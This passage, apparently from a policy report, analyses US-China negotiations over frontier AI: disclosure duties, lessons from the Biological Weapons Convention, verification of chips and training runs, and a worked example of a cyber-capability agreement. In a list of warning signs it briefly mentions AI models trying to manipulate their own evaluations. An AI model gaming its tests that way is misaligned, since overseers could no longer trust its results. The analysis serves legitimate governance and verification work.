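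Chinese developers would be harder to include in talks between companies. On 8 September, three American agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to extract capabilities from American models. China called the accusation groundless. The US government would have to give legal protection to talks between American companies and the Chinese firms it had just accused of taking their technology.

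### China's proposals and its objection

Xi set out China's position at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) reports that he called for AI to remain under human control but opposed "overstretching the national security concept" and placing one country's security above that of others. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) adds that he promoted open-source AI and offered to help developing countries, warning that unequal access could create "new historical injustices". A rule that kept the weights of capable models private would conflict with that offer, unless it applied only to the most dangerous models.

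China also launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization that month, with 29 founding member countries, including Russia and Pakistan. China had promoted the idea at international meetings since 2025, when few details were available, according to AI Safety in China. Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) reports that some observers see the organisation as a response to Pax Silica, an American-led group that works with Japan, Britain, Australia and others on AI supply chains. If China and the United States each write standards with their own partners, developers could face two sets of rules with no common threshold.

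Beijing prefers to give the United Nations the leading role. A foreign ministry spokesman said in September that China was willing to keep talking to the United States but wanted the UN to be the "main channel" for global governance (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). This position conflicts directly with Trump's opposition to global regulation, but it leaves room for bilateral talks on specific dangers, which both governments have accepted.

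China's main objection to the American slowdown proposals is that they would help contain China. Two days after Amodei's first essay appeared, the foreign ministry criticised "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", and China Daily called it a "self-serving bid for profit". The charge has some basis, because Amodei openly wants to keep China behind and runs a company that would benefit from weaker Chinese rivals. Chinese officials therefore have good reason to ask who would gain from a slowdown, although this does not make his description of the risks wrong.

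A social media account linked to Chinese state media suggested that serious talks should wait until the United States shows that safety rules work equally well on its own companies. This condition may be a delaying tactic. If it is sincere, American frameworks could help meet it, especially after audits begin in Illinois in 2028. A framework that a company can quietly weaken when a rival catches up would be much less persuasive.

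David Sacks, a senior AI adviser to Trump, said in September that China had "already rejected" a slowdown, and that the United States could neither trust China nor verify its promises. China did reject Amodei's version. But there is no public record of anyone offering China a limit that applies equally to both countries and leaves export controls aside, so its answer to such an offer is unknown.

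### What Chinese developers have said

No leading Chinese developer is known to have publicly supported or opposed a slowdown. The closest evidence is a commentary by Tsinghua CISS, a university centre on international security. It reports that Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, have recently spoken about artificial general intelligence, emphasising long-term development, safety evaluation and responsible deployment. Both could hold those views and still oppose any limit on the speed of AI development.

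Chinese executives' silence on the question is unsurprising. The government had condemned the best-known proposal within two days, so endorsing it after that would have contradicted official policy, and rejecting it would have gained them little. Companies' actions are more informative. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 by eleven days, and a DeepSeek researcher has said the company is considering whether to restrict some capabilities. A company can take such precautions with particular releases without slowing its research.

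### How far talks can go

Most analysts who favour talks want them to be narrow. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University proposes similar steps, including exchanges on how to evaluate models and joint exercises for AI emergencies. She thinks a sweeping agreement is unrealistic.

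Past negotiations support their caution. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, cites a 2015 promise by both governments not to support the theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage. It failed partly because neither side trusted the other to judge "intent". The two governments did reach their 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons, a much more specific subject. Kimmel recommends beginning with one or two such areas. A narrow subject makes it easier to tell what each side has promised, though one success and one failure can't prove a general rule.

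Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that even narrow talks need agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and approve further steps. Without such agencies, a leaders' agreement creates "a channel rather than a process". The incident channel fits that description so far, since it has no public threshold and no named staff.

In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire argues that Beijing will not negotiate about safety in good faith. He thinks only a narrow dialogue combined with maximum pressure through export controls can change its calculations, because China has little reason to accept limits while it believes it can catch up. If chip controls convinced its leaders that they could not win a race, they might prefer an agreement to falling further behind.

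Kimmel's comparison with nuclear weapons suggests that tighter chip controls could instead encourage China to put off negotiating over AI until it catches up. China appears to be building towards nuclear parity with the United States before it negotiates over those weapons, because it does not want to accept limits from a weaker position. The record since 2022 offers little support for either side of this argument. Export controls have not stopped China from joining talks on AI, but they also have not prompted any leading Chinese developer to commit publicly to withholding a dangerous model.

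In her Korea Times column, Catherine Thorbecke argues that each side should see enough of what the other fears, and how it manages those fears, to keep suspicion from becoming an excuse for recklessness. She rejects both trust and a package deal as goals. She would also separate the talks from the economic contest, so that nobody trades safety for tariffs. The two sides held their first session under the trade mechanism, which was a poor start by that standard.

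Governments can benefit from learning about each other's AI development even if it leads to nothing else. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports that former American officials said talks would give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That could make Chinese officials reluctant to speak freely, since information about a weakness is useful to an adversary as well as a partner. Published frameworks avoid part of this problem because they need not reveal what unreleased models can do.

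The most pessimistic view is that China and the United States disagree about whose AI is dangerous. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China argues that Beijing takes AI risk seriously but does not accept that China's own progress is the problem. In a September article that supports her reading, Chen Yixin, the head of China's main spy agency, warned that AI could threaten political and ideological security, and that people could use Anthropic's and OpenAI's models to attack China's critical infrastructure. American officials worry about hackers using Chinese models. Each government therefore sees a stronger case for restraining the other's developers than for restraining its own.

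That makes a joint slowdown unlikely soon, but it is less of an obstacle to the incident channel or to an exchange of testing methods. Both governments fear attacks on their infrastructure, and Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that people can misuse a powerful model anywhere, whether it comes from San Francisco or Shenzhen. The two governments can share ways of testing for that danger without first agreeing whose models cause it. A slowdown would require them to settle that disagreement, or at least to accept equal limits despite it.

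## How to write an agreement when developers disclose unequally

An agreement between the United States and China would start with public frameworks from every leading American developer and none from a leading Chinese one. Negotiators could wait for Chinese developers to publish, which may take years, or write a duty to disclose into the agreement. The second option is more practical, but negotiators would have to decide who the parties are, what they must declare and to whom, what triggers action, how compliance is checked, and what happens when a party files nothing.

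### What published frameworks can contribute

Frameworks give negotiators terms, such as threat model, capability threshold and safeguard, that break a vague worry about AI into parts two governments can discuss. The yellow and red lines of the Shanghai guidelines give Chinese officials similar terms. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* finds some common ground between G42's framework and the rules of several governments, including the idea that someone should test a model for the worst dangers before its release.

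Thresholds are harder to borrow, because OpenAI and Anthropic judge a model's help with biological weapons against different baselines. The drafters would have to pick one baseline and one test.

An agreement could also use a company's published framework as a record of its commitments. An annex could name the version in force on the day of signing, so that the company couldn't loosen its international obligation by revising the framework later. A Chinese developer without a framework could write its commitments directly into the same annex.

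No framework can prove what a company did, as the unresolved dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex shows. Much of the frameworks' wording would also fail in a treaty. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* applies the legal test used by the US committee on foreign investment, for which its author negotiated security agreements with companies. Under that test, an agreement must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The White House Accord says that its signatories "believe" each company "should" adopt controls. A government lawyer would strike out both words, because nobody can show that a company has broken such a promise. The lawyer would also strike out most of the "may" clauses in company frameworks.

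### Who should sign

Companies know their models best and could sign an agreement soonest. But they risk an antitrust suit merely by agreeing in public, and a deal between two companies would not bind a third.

Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" among regulators in the United States and China, where the people who can test models usually lack the power to stop a release. CAISI, the American centre, tests American models under voluntary arrangements and doesn't license them. In China, many of the best technical experts work at institutes that can't demand access to a company's most advanced models or its internal logs, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper Delo. The commentary puts CAISI's annual budget at 15 million dollars, compared with almost 90 million for its British counterpart.

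States are the best signatories because they can bind all their developers at once, provided that each names one agency with technical staff to run the agreement. MacCarthy and Schonander's *How the US and China Can Cooperate to Reduce Urgent AI Risks* instead recommends that experts exchange testing methods without binding commitments, and that the talks exclude open-source development. That may well be an easier start, but it isn't enough for an agreement on dangerous releases, because it leaves out the open-weight models that the leading Chinese developers release.

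Other countries could join later by filing the same declarations. The European AI Office may already hold a framework from Mistral, in which case it would only need permission to share it.

### What each party declares, and to whom

A declaration should be short enough that a company with no framework can complete it in its first year, and specific enough that someone can later show it to be false. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by American, Chinese and European researchers, treat turning broad goals into concrete, checkable claims as a task in its own right. A minimum might contain:

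- the model's name, its planned release date, and whether the weights will be public
- its results on the agreed tests
- the result that would have stopped the release
- the safeguards, and which of them would survive if users altered the weights
- any serious incident since the last declaration

Chinese developers have so far avoided the third item. For incidents, GCSP cites New York's 72-hour deadline and Chinese provisions on rapid reporting, which suggests that a common deadline is feasible.

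| Recipient | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Every government, customer and rival can use it | Companies leave out anything sensitive |
| The developer's own regulator | Companies can be candid | The other country learns nothing |
| The other country's agency | The party that needs reassurance gets it | It could exploit what it learns, especially about software flaws |
| A neutral body | It can compare both sides' files in confidence | No such body exists for AI |

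A neutral body would need more than an archive. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites the inspectors of the chemical weapons treaty as a useful precedent, but notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency works only with the consent of its member states and can't enforce anything alone. Until a comparable body exists for AI, the parties could publish the first item of each declaration and send the rest to the other side's agency.

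### Fifty years of the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention has relied on declarations without verification for decades. It took effect in 1975 as the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapons, and it has no inspectors. In 1986 its members agreed to exchange information every year to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions". Each government is supposed to report by 15 April on its research laboratories and biodefence programmes, unusual outbreaks of disease, publication of research, relevant laws, past weapons work and vaccine factories.

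Fewer than half of the Biological Weapons Convention's members filed their confidence-building forms in any year before 2021, according to *BWC confidence-building measures* by Shearer, Potter and colleagues. Filing has since increased. Shearer and colleagues count 104 returns in 2023, and CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) gives 113 for 2024, about 60 per cent of the membership. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025) reports another 108 from the 189 members by 12 September 2025.

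Even when governments file returns, the convention gives nobody the job of analysing them, checking them for gaps or asking a government to explain one. Only 31 of the 104 returns from 2023 are public, though members can read the rest. The support unit that distributes them was due to grow to four staff. Members still disagree about whether filing is compulsory. Shearer and colleagues interviewed 53 experts, many of whom worried about inaccurate or missing information, and several of whom thought governments shared only what they wanted to share. Interviewees also said that low participation makes the returns look less useful, so fewer governments think filing is worth the work.

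The returns have not settled the most serious suspicions. In 2005 the US State Department accused Russia of keeping an offensive biological weapons programme, citing Moscow's resistance to giving information as one of its reasons, as the Arms Control Association (2005) reported. In 2022 the department said that China had failed to disclose the full extent of weapons work carried out until 1987, and that Chinese officials had refused for a second year to meet American counterparts about it, according to The Washington Times (2022). The department repeated the charge of non-disclosure in 2025 (The Washington Times (2025)). These are one government's accusations against its rivals, and it had other grounds for some of them. Still, the convention never had a process for questioning an incomplete return, which might have cleared up some of the doubt or exposed a lie.

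Several delegations told Shearer and colleagues that compiling the forms taught them what laboratories their own country had. Two features of the system are worth copying for AI. A cover page lets a government tick "nothing to declare", which distinguishes an empty return from a missing one. Japan has also promoted a gradual approach in which a new participant begins with a single form. A Chinese developer could likewise start by disclosing only its cyber results. CBW Events warns against simplifying too far, because simpler forms bring in more returns that may contain less information.

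### Wagman's pact without trust

Wagman proposes a pact for governments that expect each other to cheat. They would agree on a few catastrophes that neither wants, on early warning signs, and on which development steps must slow or stop when those signs appear. They would not have to agree on values, censorship or a permanent limit on the pace of development. The warning signs she suggests include fast growth in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, increasingly sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their evaluations, sharp gains in biological or cyber ability, and unusual jumps in computing power.

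Slowing development before a model becomes dangerous is sensible, because a rule that takes effect only once the danger exists comes too late. But some warning signs are much easier for a rival to see than others. A new data centre is hard to hide, while only the developer sees its model trying to fool a test. The definitions of these signs would also have to stay fixed. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research twice in five months, and a treaty partner would have seen each revision as a way out of the agreement.

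Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible. She aims to make cheating detectable enough, and the penalty large enough, that complying is the better choice. Suppose a secret violation is worth 10 units to a government, which keeps the gain even if caught. If the chance of detection is 40 per cent, the penalty must exceed 25 units to deter it, because 0.4 × 25 = 10. If the chance rises to 80 per cent, a penalty above 12.5 units is enough. A larger penalty can therefore make up for weaker monitoring, and vice versa.

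The penalty is the weakest part of the plan in *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing* (Wagman, 2026). Wagman models the plan on the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and whose risk group she once chaired. Expert panels would assess companies and states, compliance would bring market access, and violations would bring increasing penalties. Such pressure works on a country that needs foreign banks. The United States and China are much harder to punish, so Wagman wants a coalition as broad as the G20 behind any bilateral deal. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that financial rules operate through banks, whereas a developer with its own chips doesn't go through an intermediary. Someone running a downloaded model doesn't go through one either.

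### The objection that nobody could verify China's promises

David Sacks rejected the comparison with Cold War arms control in September 2026, saying that the United States could neither trust China nor verify its promises, the Associated Press reported. If he is right, an agreement would restrain American companies and leave China free to cheat.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) explains that nuclear treaties rest on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently. Under the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, for example, inspectors told missile types apart by their neutron emissions. No comparable measurement can yet show that an AI system will not cause harm.

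But governments can promise many things besides harmlessness, and some of those promises are easy to check.

| Promise | Can a rival check it? | How |
|---|---|---|
| To file a declaration on time | Now | Look at the register |
| To give notice before releasing weights | Now, once the weights appear | Compare the dates |
| To report an open-weight model's true score | Now, once the weights appear | Repeat the test |
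| To keep declared chips in a declared data centre | Now, with access to the premises | Count the chips and install cameras |
| To keep chips in a declared country | Soon, but a state could cheat until chip security improves | Time the chips' replies to trusted servers |
| To test the same closed model that the company uses | Only with better hardware security | Run the model in a sealed part of the chip |
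| To carry out no large secret training run | Only with new technology and access | Account for the chips' work and look for hidden ones |
| To prevent misuse of downloaded weights | No | No method exists |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that inspectors could begin counting chips immediately if governments let them in, and that such access can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet. Most of the other methods it reviewed needed years of research.

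Checking a chip's location remotely relies on the speed of light. If a chip answers a trusted server within 10 milliseconds, it can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal could make a longer round trip in that time. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) considers the technique usable with existing technology and suggests trying it on export controls first, so that governments can learn whether it works before an AI agreement depends on it. The weak point is the secret key each chip uses to sign its replies, because someone who extracts it can make the chip appear to be elsewhere.

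To rule out a secret training run, inspectors would have to account for how the chips were used. A data centre running 10,000 chips for 90 days provides 900,000 chip-days. If inspectors confirm what the chips were doing for 850,000 of those, the remaining 50,000 are too few for a forbidden run that needs 200,000. Inspectors might confirm the declared work by repeating samples of it in a data centre that both sides trust, but nobody has built one. They would also have to make sure that no chips were hidden elsewhere.

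*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways of catching a violation. Three use hardware: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three use people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. A government could start using the human methods with little preparation, although nobody knows how well they would work against a state that punishes informers. The hardware methods would probably remain open to evasion until researchers solve several hard problems.

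Sacks is therefore right that neither country could at present verify a general slowdown with confidence, but wrong if he means that China could make no checkable promise at all. Access is the larger obstacle in the near term for both sides. Kimmel found China hesitant to offer the transparency that arms control requires, and Washington seems equally unlikely to admit Chinese inspectors to OpenAI's data centres. Research can reduce how much access inspectors need, which is one reason Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want the United States to speed up work on verification. But published methods could also guide evaders, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges.

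### What follows from silence

A Chinese developer's failure to publish a safety framework is weak evidence about its safety practices today, because nobody in China expects it to publish one. If an agreement gave developers a form to fill in and a deadline, a missing entry in the register would be stronger evidence.

Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors may presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate, and that an agreement can define the refusal itself as a breach. The second rule is safer for a first AI agreement. A company may file a form late because it is overworked, and a government that treated the delay as proof of a secret programme could cause the panic it wanted to avoid. The agreement could allow seven days for a reminder and another seven for a meeting between the agencies, then suspend some benefit automatically.

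If one party fails to make a required disclosure, the agreement could suspend its access to early warnings about software flaws. This would hurt that party without making anyone's models more dangerous. The agreement should not let the other side relax its safeguards in response. If one missing form released every American developer from its own safeguards, the agreement would reproduce the escape clauses in company frameworks.

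### A worked agreement on cyber capability

Suppose the American developer of a fictional model called Heron has a public safety framework, and a Chinese company without one is about to release the weights of a model called Egret. Their governments agree on a threshold for cyber capabilities and on two weeks' notice before the release of any model that crosses it.

| Choice | Terms |
|---|---|
| Parties | Both governments sign, bind their developer and name one agency |
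| Declaration | Test score, release date, safeguards, and a digital fingerprint of the weights |
| Recipient | The other agency; the public sees only that a notice exists |
| Trigger | Working attacks on at least 16 per cent of 400 test tasks |
| Check | The other side's testers repeat the test |
| Silence | Suspension of shared warnings about software flaws |

Cyber is a difficult subject to begin with, because each country accuses the other of hacking it. The American government also keeps its benchmark for dangerous cyber ability classified, so the two agencies would have to write a new one. Each agency would supply half the tasks and replace them after every use, since a company could train on old ones.

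The governments are worried about models that succeed at 20 per cent of such tasks. With 400 tasks, chance can move a score by about four percentage points in either direction, so they set the trigger at 16 per cent. They test open-weight models with the refusals removed, because users will remove them.

On 1 March the Chinese company declares that Egret solved 96 tasks, or 24 per cent, and that it will release the weights on 15 March. The Chinese agency tells its American counterpart the next day. The company sends the flaws Egret has found to the maintainers of the affected software rather than to the American agency, which might be tempted to use them. Reporting flaws this way has a fair chance of working. Kimmel asked seven former American officials to rate twelve topics for talks with China, and using AI to close flaws in open-source software was one of only two that they gave better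 than even odds. Z.ai's eleven-day delay of GLM-5.3 suggests that the two-week wait before release is also commercially bearable.

On 15 March the Chinese company releases the weights. American testers compute the fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and it matches the declaration. They repeat the test and get 25 per cent. The company has kept every promise, but a dangerous model is now available to anyone. The agreement required notice but didn't specify what score should keep the weights private. A good framework would have specified this, so the company's lack of one left a gap in the agreement.

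The Chinese government might be able to fill this gap. In July, MacCarthy (2026) wrote in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* that China was moving towards keeping its most capable models closed and could adapt its existing review of chatbots to safety. No rule requiring closure stopped Moonshot from openly releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, but Delo reports that officials have visited Chinese laboratories to discuss limits on releasing the most advanced models.

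Heron causes the opposite problem, because its developer publishes more about its rules but is harder to check. Beijing can read in the developer's framework what is supposed to happen at each threshold, but the weights are private, so Chinese testers can't confirm the declared 30 per cent. They could test Heron over the internet, though the company might give them a weaker version. The company may also have used the model internally for four months before giving notice of its release. The drafters could require notice at first internal use instead, but then only an inspector, an informer or a spy would discover a breach.

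If Egret's developer had given no notice, the breach would have been obvious within days, because American testers would have had the weights, a score above the trigger and an empty register. But by then the harm would have been irreversible.

A model can also cross the threshold after its release. Suppose Egret had scored 12 per cent, so no notice was due, and a group in a third country then raised its score to 26 per cent with the kind of further training that produced GLM-5.3. The group has not signed the agreement, and the Chinese company may not know that the group exists. The agencies could account for this by giving each open-weight model a fixed amount of extra cyber training before the test. This would catch some cases but miss those where a group has a bigger budget or a better method.

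Verification offers little help at that stage. The methods Baker and colleagues describe are meant for thousands of chips working for months, but a criminal can run a downloaded model on far fewer. Scher and Thiergart's most promising way of monitoring a model's use works only if its weights stay in a guarded data centre. The two agencies could still warn each other about attacks and ask hosting sites to remove the files, but copies would remain on private machines in countries that never joined.
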